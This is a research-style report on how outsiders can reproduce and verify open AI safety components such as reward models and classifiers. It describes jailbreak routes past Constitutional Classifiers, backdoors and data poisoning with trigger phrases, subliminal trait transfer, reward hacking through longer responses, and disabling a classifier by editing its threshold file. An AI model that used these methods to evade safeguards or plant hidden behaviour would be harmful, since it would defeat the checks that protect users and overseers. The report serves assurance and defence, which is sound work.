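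Other recipes are more stable. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenThoughts-Agent, an open set of data and methods for training agents. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model three times with nearly the same reinforcement learning setup. Its average score ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the main benchmarks and from 26.5% to 28.5% on benchmarks the team had not used during development. The team stopped the runs at slightly different points and used a different learning rate for one of them, so these ranges don't isolate the effect of the random seed.

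Scores on a single benchmark can vary more than the average does. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the three runs scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%. Some of this variation is measurement error. When Raoof and colleagues tested one finished model twice, most of its scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but its score on 50 finance tasks changed by about 11 points. They concluded that their pipeline is reproducible to within about two points on average, which is small compared with the roughly five points that reinforcement learning added on the main benchmarks.

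The benchmarks measure coding and computer use, so the two-point figure can't serve as a margin for a safety component, but the same procedure would still apply. A team that publishes a recipe can train the component several times, test at least one trained version twice, and report the spread across training runs and the spread across repeated tests. It can also name the exact version of the code, as Raoof and colleagues do for three repositories.

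### Values that come from the base model

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, with whatever that model learned in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of this survives training on human preferences in ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma.

The researchers wrote 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Each reward model scored single words as answers. To relate the words to values, the researchers used dictionaries compiled and validated by psychologists. One dictionary covers agency, meaning individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion, meaning relationships with others, with words such as "love" and "friends". For each reward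 model and question, they compared the median rank of the agency words with that of the communion words.

When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. Among their ten top-scoring words for the best thing, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

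The preference data can't explain all of this. Some of the same researchers had earlier studied two reward models from one developer, both trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, also showed differences between the Llama and Gemma families. When ranking words as the best thing, Llama-based reward models placed words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based ones placed words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The rankings for the worst thing were less consistent, and only the care words clearly reversed, so the differences in agency and communion words are the firmest evidence.

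Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the language models. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to the words. The researchers then asked which reward model would turn Gemma into Llama if someone used it for RLHF. In theory, such a reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. But this ratio can be enormous for nonsense that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

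$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that Gemma gives a word and $q$ is the probability that Llama gives it. If Gemma answers "Love" 40% of the time and Llama 10%, the score is 0.25 × ln 0.25, or about −0.35. A word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger ratio but a score close to zero.

For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 words and word fragments. "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

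To see whether preference data removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models with identical settings. They used either about 77,000 pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. With the Skywork data, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, then stayed roughly constant without closing. The amount of data affected the gap, while the choice of dataset made little difference. They estimate that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 pairs or more.

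Many open datasets are smaller than that. For example, a reward model trained only on the roughly 40,000 samples of HelpSteer3-Preference would probably still reflect its base model's values.

More training data doesn't always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and its difference from the Llama one remained after training on the largest dataset. The researchers also found a marked gap between another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models, which were trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its biases too. ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' method for helping reward models transfer, also keeps internal activations close to the original model's, so it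 could have the same side effect.

These experiments measured how reward models score single words, not how assistants behave. Earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, but the experiments don't show how much a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" would affect an assistant's advice to someone choosing between a job and a relationship. They do show that the preference data in a recipe don't fully determine what the reward model prefers. Reward models with high scores on the same benchmark can have different preferences, so a team that moves a recipe to another base model needs to compare the old and new reward models on questions about values as well as on benchmarks. The researchers have published the code for their test.

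### One recipe on two model families

The base model can also decide which of two recipes is better. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, introduce PARED, a method that makes a reward from example answers instead of preference pairs. It reduces each response to eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness from a Gemma model. A simple classifier learns to tell the example answers from the policy model's own. If $D$ is the probability it gives that a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is one of the examples, the reward is

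$$r(x,y) = \ln D(x,y)$$

A response gets a reward of −0.22 if the classifier gives it an 80% probability of being an example, and −1.61 if the probability is 20%. The policy model therefore learns to write responses whose eight numbers look like those of the examples.

The researchers used 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written, half for adults and half for children. They applied the same recipe to Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare each result with the instruction-tuned model it started from. These are the shares of comparisons that the new model won, leaving out ties:

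| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the examples (SFT) | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the two ratings alone | 73.8% | 75.9% |

A model no better than its starting point would win 50%. On Qwen, every version of the recipe helped. On Gemma, only the combination of SFT and PARED clearly helped, and its advantage over SFT came from the children's prompts. The percentages aren't directly comparable between columns because the two starting models may not have been equally good. But the order of the last two rows also reverses, so a developer who chose PARED based on the Qwen results would have done better on Gemma with the simpler reward.

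One reason may be that Gemma's responses barely moved towards the examples. When the researchers applied PARED without SFT, a measure of the distance between the policy model's responses and the examples fell by 69% on Qwen but only 10% on Gemma, and they don't establish why. The result fits Malik and colleagues' finding with RewardBench 2 that the starting checkpoint mattered more for reinforcement learning than the benchmark score did.

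Leaving a small detail out of the instructions could also make a rerun perform much worse. PARED, for example, retrains its classifier as the policy model changes. When Wiliński and colleagues instead trained the classifier once and froze it, the Qwen model after SFT began writing longer responses, which scored higher. Its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and it won 58.1% of comparisons. With retraining, responses stayed near 650 tokens and the model won 85.8%.

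### Rebuilding Constitutional Classifiers from the paper

Anthropic has published a paper about its Constitutional Classifiers but not their weights, so another team has to build its own version. The recipe in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a constitution that lists permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes requests in each category along with harmful and harmless responses. Another model filters out accidental refusals.

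The team then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. In a separate process, a language model generates new attacks. The team also adds harmless text collected from outside contractors to limit false alarms.

One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the response as the assistant writes it. The second has to judge an unfinished response, so Anthropic trained it to predict after every token whether the complete response will be harmful. For a response of $T$ tokens with the label $y$, the training loss is

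$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\,p_{T'}\big)$$

where $p_{T'}$ is the predicted probability of harm after $T'$ tokens and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ penalises predictions that are far from the label. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and its weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly it regularises the training.

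A reader could easily miss how $p_{T'}$ is calculated. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest classifier score so far works better than the more obvious choice, the score at the current token. Suppose the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and the system stops a response once a score reaches 0.6. It will stop at the second token and can't undo that, so the lower third score has no effect. Using 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 in training matches how the system behaves in use.

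The output classifier reads only the response, so a user might get past it by first agreeing on a code with the assistant. Anthropic therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes.

Even a perfect copy of both classifiers could fail because of the software around them. During Anthropic's tests, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. The team found the error after one participant seemed to have beaten the system completely.

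The paper refers readers to appendices for the full constitutions and prompt templates, but the team says in a footnote that it left out "certain details to preserve system security", without listing them. Outsiders also lack Anthropic's helpful-only model. The published recipe is therefore deliberately incomplete, and another team that followed it and got worse results could not tell whether the cause was its own mistake or a missing detail.

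*HaloGuard 1.0* takes up the idea of generating training data from a constitution, but much else is different:

| | Constitutional Classifiers | HaloGuard 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Text checked | Inputs, and responses as they appear | Prompts only |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 29 harmful areas, from weapons to copyright |
| Source of examples | Helpful-only model, with harmless text from contractors | Language models imitating the style of real prompts |
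| Starting model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen3.5, with 0.8 or 4 billion parameters |
| Main test | Attacks by people competing for rewards | Seven public benchmarks |

HaloGuard's developers wrote the harmless counterpart to each harmful subcategory from one of nine angles, such as law, history or journalism, and tied it to real statutes, cases or incidents. They used a search-based check to find and correct wrong references, which made up about 3% of the total. They also kept each harmful prompt, its counterpart and all translations together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model might have scored well because it had seen the topics in training, rather than because it could judge intent.

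Anthropic tested two versions of its classifiers in different ways. For the prototype, it invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a method of attack that works on nearly all harmful questions in an area, and offered up to $15,000 for getting detailed answers to ten questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, but the prototype also refused many harmless requests. In an automated test of a later version, the guarded assistant refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. This version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the assistant by 23.7%.

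HaloGuard's smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0% for the best of the other open classifiers. That is a good result for its size, but the benchmarks don't show whether people who spent thousands of hours attacking it would find a universal jailbreak. The developers describe a programme of continuous attacks but leave publishing its results over time to future work.

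HaloGuard reuses Anthropic's idea but does not reproduce its classifiers. A reproduction would need at least the same area of harm, a classifier for responses and a comparable test with human attackers. Still, HaloGuard provides evidence, which the original paper could not, that generating training data from a constitution also works for another team, on a small open model and across many kinds of harm.

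It works much worse in some languages. In the developers' multilingual test, the smaller model wrongly flagged 16.2% of safe prompts in European languages and Hebrew, but 68.5% in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The larger model had the same weakness, which the developers attribute to limited training data.

HaloGuard's recipe would be hard to reproduce too. The developers conclude that others can inspect the constitution and rerun the pipeline, but they describe the release as model weights and print only one policy in full, as an example. Astroware's model card for an earlier classifier built on Qwen3Guard, *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, calls the training dataset "proprietary".

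The HaloGuard report also contains contradictions that would make its results harder to reproduce. It gives two counts of the packed training sequences used for the smaller model, 703,815 and 452,180. For the larger model, it gives a false-positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7% in one place, but 3.5% and 9.6% in another. It still marks the exact output format as "to confirm."

### Generators, contractors and computing

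Many recipes depend on models that only their owners can run. Olmo 3 relied on GPT-4.1, PARED used examples from GPT-5.1, and HaloGuard used Grok 4.20 to translate its prompts into 25 languages. If a provider withdraws such a model, nobody can generate more examples of the same kind for a new policy, language or base model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos say only that two commercial models from one family wrote their Greek reasoning, so other teams can't repeat that step even while the models are available.

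Recipes for safety components are also harder to reproduce because the generator must write or translate harmful text without refusing. HaloGuard's translators typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language. One refusal in Swahili got past a filter that looked for English phrases and entered the data with a harmless label. The developers then switched to a filter that compares the meaning of each translation with 16 typical refusals. They report that Indic and Southeast Asian languages lost the most harmful examples to refusals, and these languages also have the highest rates of false alarms. If a provider made its model refuse more often, rerunning the same recipe could therefore produce a worse classifier. Anthropic avoided this problem by using a helpful-only model.

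Replacing a missing generator with a newer or stronger one is risky. Raoof and colleagues had five models solve the same kinds of tasks and trained a student on each model's solutions. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on the benchmarks, but its student did worst, averaging 11.9%. The student of GLM 4.7, an older model, averaged 18.2%. GLM 4.7 also has public weights, so other teams can keep running the same version.

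Terms of use can stop a team from using examples it can download. Wang and colleagues raised this problem for datasets that GPT-4 labelled. A company selling a product trained on PARED's examples would have to check what OpenAI allows for GPT-5.1.

Without the instructions given to annotators, it is harder to judge whether a rerun has succeeded. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their classifier's apparent mistakes on English benchmarks and decided that 731 of the benchmark labels were wrong under their constitution. For example, one benchmark had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. The developers had an interest in this verdict, and outsiders could check it only if they knew which rules the original annotators had followed. Similarly, another team would have to commission its own version of Anthropic's harmless data, and different instructions to the contractors could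 change how often the classifier blocks legitimate requests.

Computing is a smaller obstacle for classifiers than for agents. Training the smaller HaloGuard took eight hours on two H100 processors, which would cost about $32 at $2 per processor-hour, not counting data generation. The reinforcement learning run for OpenThoughts-Agent took about 46 hours on 24 processors, or roughly $2,200 at the same rate. Choosing its data cost far more, about $30,000 at that rate, because Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks at 160 processor-hours each. Someone rerunning the finished recipe can skip that search, but may have to repeat part of it if they change the base model, because the team tested its choices only on Qwen3 models.

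Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford the 11 runs per recipe needed to test the largest difference they found between recipes. A dozen training runs of a classifier as small as HaloGuard's would cost less than $400, so HaloGuard's developers could publish how much results vary between runs along with the recipe.

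## What each kind of release lets outsiders check

Safety assurance is evidence, open to checking by others, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a company runs a homework assistant for children that combines a public language model with a downloaded safety classifier. Parents and regulators need to know how that combination handles children's questions at the classifier threshold the company has chosen. A good benchmark score for the classifier on adults' prompts is relevant but isn't enough to show this.

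Someone assessing the classifier, or any other alignment component, may want to check four claims about it. How far they can do so depends on what the developer released:

| Claim | Hosted access | Weights | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the component the developer tested | No, because the provider can change it | Yes, if the file matches the one in the test report | No, because retraining produces a different file |
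| It performs as reported | Yes, until the provider changes it, if outsiders may submit the test data | Yes, with the test data and thresholds | Only for the retrained copy |
| Its training data contain nothing harmful or hidden | No | No | Partly, if the recipe includes the data |
| It still works after the surrounding model changes | Only by testing again | Only by testing again | Only by testing again, perhaps after retraining |

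### A fixed file or a visible origin

Everyone who downloads the same weights has the same component, so one person's test results apply to every copy run in the same way. But the weights don't show which examples they were trained on. An outsider may find that a classifier handles some subject badly but be unable to tell whether the labels were wrong, examples were missing, or someone tampered with the data.

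A recipe lets an outsider read the training data and see who or what labelled it. Retraining produces a new component, and the original's test results don't apply to it because repeat runs can differ by several points.

Publishing both the weights and the recipe is better than publishing only one, but it doesn't prove that the weights came from the recipe. A developer could publish clean data alongside weights trained on something else. An outsider who retrained the component and got slightly different results couldn't tell whether the difference came from chance or from different training data.

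Intermediate checkpoints can narrow this gap. The Pythia models come with full training code, checkpoints and the optimiser's saved state. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used these to resume one model's pretraining from the halfway point. If a component's developer published the same material, an outsider could rerun a short stretch of training and check whether the result came close to the next checkpoint. This would take much less compute than repeating the whole run.

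Hosted access is usually enough for outsiders to measure performance. One exception is OpenAI's image classifier. Outsiders can't repeat the tests in its model card because they can't legally hold the images.

When the surrounding model changes, the system can become less safe even if the component works as before. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful prompts, and the assistant complies with 5% of those that get through. The system then gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of harmful prompts. If the company switches to an assistant that complies with 20%, the figure rises to 2%. A reward model or safety adapter may also stop working properly itself. For example, a reward model can give poor results in reinforcement learning when it comes from a different lineage than the model being trained. In either case, the company can use old test results to predict how the new combination will behave,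 but it has to test that combination to confirm the prediction.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an outsider runs 3,000 independent tests on a component and it passes them all. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one for which this probability is 5%:

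$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 tests, $p$ is about 0.1%, so the outsider can say with 95% confidence that the component fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. If a product receives a million harmful requests a year, that still allows up to 1,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 tests without a failure.

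The result holds only for the copy the outsider tested. If the developer retrains the component from the same recipe, getting the same assurance about the new copy takes another 3,000 tests.

The limit also holds only for the distribution the test prompts came from. Testing 3,000 English prompts reveals little about how the component responds to Hindi ones. The tests must be independent too. If the outsider wrote 300 requests and reworded each ten times, the component will probably respond similarly to every version of a request. In the worst case, the test counts as only 300 independent prompts, and the limit rises to 1%.

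Current safety classifiers are far from passing such a test. The smaller HaloGuard 1.0 model has an average miss rate of 9.5%. An outsider who observed that rate on 3,000 harmful prompts from one source could place the true rate between about 8.5% and 10.6%. That range is narrow enough to check a developer's figure if the outsider uses the same test data and labels.

### Hidden behaviour in weights and data

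Random testing is a poor way to find deliberately hidden behaviour. A backdoor, for example, is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If ordinary users type that phrase once in a million messages, 3,000 tests drawn from ordinary traffic have a 0.3% chance of including it. The component would almost certainly pass, and the calculated failure rate would be correct for ordinary users but wouldn't apply to an attacker who knows the phrase.

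An attacker can put a backdoor into weights and upload them as a helpful component, or add poisoned examples to public data and wait for someone to train on them. Souly and colleagues tested the second attack by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

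The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on data that included poisoned examples, so that it complied with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly, so building a component on a poisoned base model may not remove the backdoor.

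None of these experiments used a reward model or safety classifier, and the number of poisoned examples needed to compromise one may differ. But they show why a large public dataset is hard to check by reading samples. Suppose 250 of the roughly 97,000 prompts in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' recipe were poisoned. Someone who read 1,000 at random would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If the same number were hidden among Skywork's 26 million preference pairs, the chance would be about 1%. The reader would also have to recognise the poisoned example. A program can search all the data, but only for patterns someone has thought to look for.

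Some recipes rebuild a dataset from its original sources, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues' scripts do. If someone later alters one of those sources, the next user may train on different data without noticing. A recipe that records a fingerprint of every source file lets users detect such changes, but it won't help if a file was already poisoned when its fingerprint was recorded.

### Traits passed on through generated data

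Reading all the data may not be enough if a language model wrote it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

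The effect can be large, but it varies a great deal. With Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. For some animals, however, the student became less likely to name the teacher's favourite, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight further tasks, although in the summarisation task a preference for whales passed on almost perfectly and one for giraffes did not pass on at all.

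An outsider with the full dataset might find nothing wrong. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences generated by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary sequences, and it did barely better than guessing.

Cloud and colleagues found that traits did not pass between models that started from different random weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. For example, Qwen named cats in 1.2% of its answers after training on numbers generated by an OLMo model with a preference for cats, compared with 2.0% before.

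Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, searched for weaker effects by training thousands of small students with different settings. They counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and by how much it had increased in those cases:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
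|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Sharing a base model is therefore not necessary for the effect, but it makes the effect far stronger. A developer can reduce the risk by generating data with a model unrelated to the one being trained, and outsiders can check this if the recipe names both models. They might want to look more closely at Qwen3Guard, since other Qwen models labelled its training data. Nobody has shown that it acquired a hidden trait this way, and a label carries much less information than a long sequence of numbers, but outsiders can't investigate without the training samples.

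Preference data may need more care, because changing the base model offers less protection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studied preference pairs selected from a larger dataset to encourage a trait. The pairs looked unrelated to the trait, yet DPO training on them strengthened it in the model used to select them and in four unrelated models. The paper's detection method, SALVE, recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait. This suggests that access to preference data could help outsiders find such a trait even when reading the pairs doesn't reveal it. The experiments trained policy models directly, so they don't show whether a reward model trained on the same pairs would pass the trait on.

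Testing the weights can also miss a trait if the test prompt differs from the one used in training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. They trained it with Qwen's standard system prompt, the hidden text that introduces each conversation. The fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt, but in 12.9% without any system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A developer who publishes a component should therefore include the exact prompt format from training, and testers should use both that format and the one planned for the product.

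Nief and colleagues conclude that LoRA training produces the effect, because it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. But Tang and colleagues found it after training every weight of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The disagreement matters more for classifiers and reward models, whose developers may train every weight, than for safety adapters, most of which use LoRA.

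### Hashes, signatures and inventories

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. If a test report includes the hash of the component, anyone with a copy can confirm that it is the one that was tested. This doesn't work for a hosted component, because its users never receive the file.

Someone who replaces a file on a web page could also replace the hash published there. A digital signature solves this by linking the hash to its publisher, who signs it with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for signing models. The format lists every file in a release with its hash, and one signature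 covers the whole list.

Signing the whole list matters for alignment components because an attacker may not need to change the weights. An attacker could stop HaloGuard 1.0 from blocking anything by raising the values in its threshold file high enough. A classifier that reads its policy at run time could fail in the same way if someone edited the policy. For a safety adapter, the signed list should also identify the exact base checkpoint.

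A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the publisher is honest or competent. If the training data contained a backdoor, the signature on the resulting weights will still be valid. Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights" and presents signing as only a first step towards trusting them.

A component inventory lists each part of a system with its version and supplier. For the homework assistant, it might include the language model, the classifier, the threshold file and the content policy, each with its hash. If researchers found a flaw in the classifier, the company could quickly work out which of its products were affected. If someone updated the language model, the change in its hash would show that the old test results no longer covered the system. But an inventory doesn't show that the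 parts work well together, and it is useful only if it is complete.

Developers could add information about a component's origin to these records. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes tamper-proof records of such metadata, and Maruseac and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the two groups were working to add training-data sources to the signing format. A signature on such a record would prove what the developer had said about the data. This could help outsiders hold the developer to that statement later, but they would still need the data to check whether it is true.

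### What openness definitions require

A developer may call a component "open source" but release much less than an outsider needs. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that requires users to be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must therefore provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

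The definition covers separately released components, because it applies the same requirements to a whole system, a model, a set of weights or any other structural element. An Apache licence on the weights is not enough to meet them. Shieldstral, for example, wouldn't qualify, because Mistral didn't publish its training code.

Data information must include where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered them, and how people or models labelled them. It must also list every dataset that is public or available from third parties, including for a fee. But the developer doesn't have to publish data that it can't share. All Things Open explains that copyright law often permits training on material but not redistributing it, and that requiring developers to publish all their training data would rule out open-source AI trained on private medical records. In principle, a classifier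 trained on illegal images could meet the definition if its developer published the weights, the code and a full description of the data.

This compromise weakens assurance because a description may be enough to build a similar component, but it doesn't let anyone search the original examples for poisoned ones. The definition also doesn't specify how close the new component must be to count as "substantially equivalent".

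*The Model Openness Framework* requires the training datasets in its top class. It applies to every kind of machine-learning model, including classifiers and reward models. Safety adapters fit less neatly, since the framework treats an adapter's code as part of the release of the model the adapter modifies. According to the framework, outsiders can't confirm all of a developer's claims about a release in the lowest class.

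Under the framework, a release qualifies for a class only if every required item except the training datasets has an open licence. Meta's Llama 2 licence does not meet this requirement because it restricts use. The four Skywork reward models released under later Llama licences would probably fail for the same reason, but outsiders can download and test them as easily as the four released under Apache 2.0.

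### EU rules for open models

The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure, mainly for general-purpose models. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of these models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information on its architecture and use, is exempt from the first two duties. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

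For most open models, the public is therefore entitled to a summary of the training content but not to the data, the training code or any test results. Existing providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

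Separately released safety components mostly seem to fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But under the guidelines, a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, isn't general-purpose, however much computing went into it. By the same reasoning, a classifier that returns a label or a reward model that returns a score would probably be exempt. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment.

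The guidelines are less clear about components that a developer builds from its own general-purpose model. They treat any later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, not as a new model, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers, which can still write text, might share the obligations of the gpt-oss models. But the rule about narrow tasks could mean that they don't.

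Someone who adapts another company's model is unlikely to take on that company's obligations. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, the Commission treats someone as the provider of a modified model if the change uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Alignment components use far less. The entire post-training of Olmo 3's first large Think model took about a fifth as long as the rest of its development, and a LoRA adapter or a small classifier would need a tiny fraction of that.

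The rules can still affect safety components indirectly. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and a safety classifier may be one of the main ways it reduces them. The provider can count such a safeguard towards this duty, although the Commission won't accept it as grounds for excluding the model from the systemic-risk category. The provider would then have to reassess the risk as the model changed, and a company relying on a component needs that kind of retesting. But the Act requires the authorities to keep trade secrets and other information they obtain under Article 53 confidential, so outsiders may never see the evidence.
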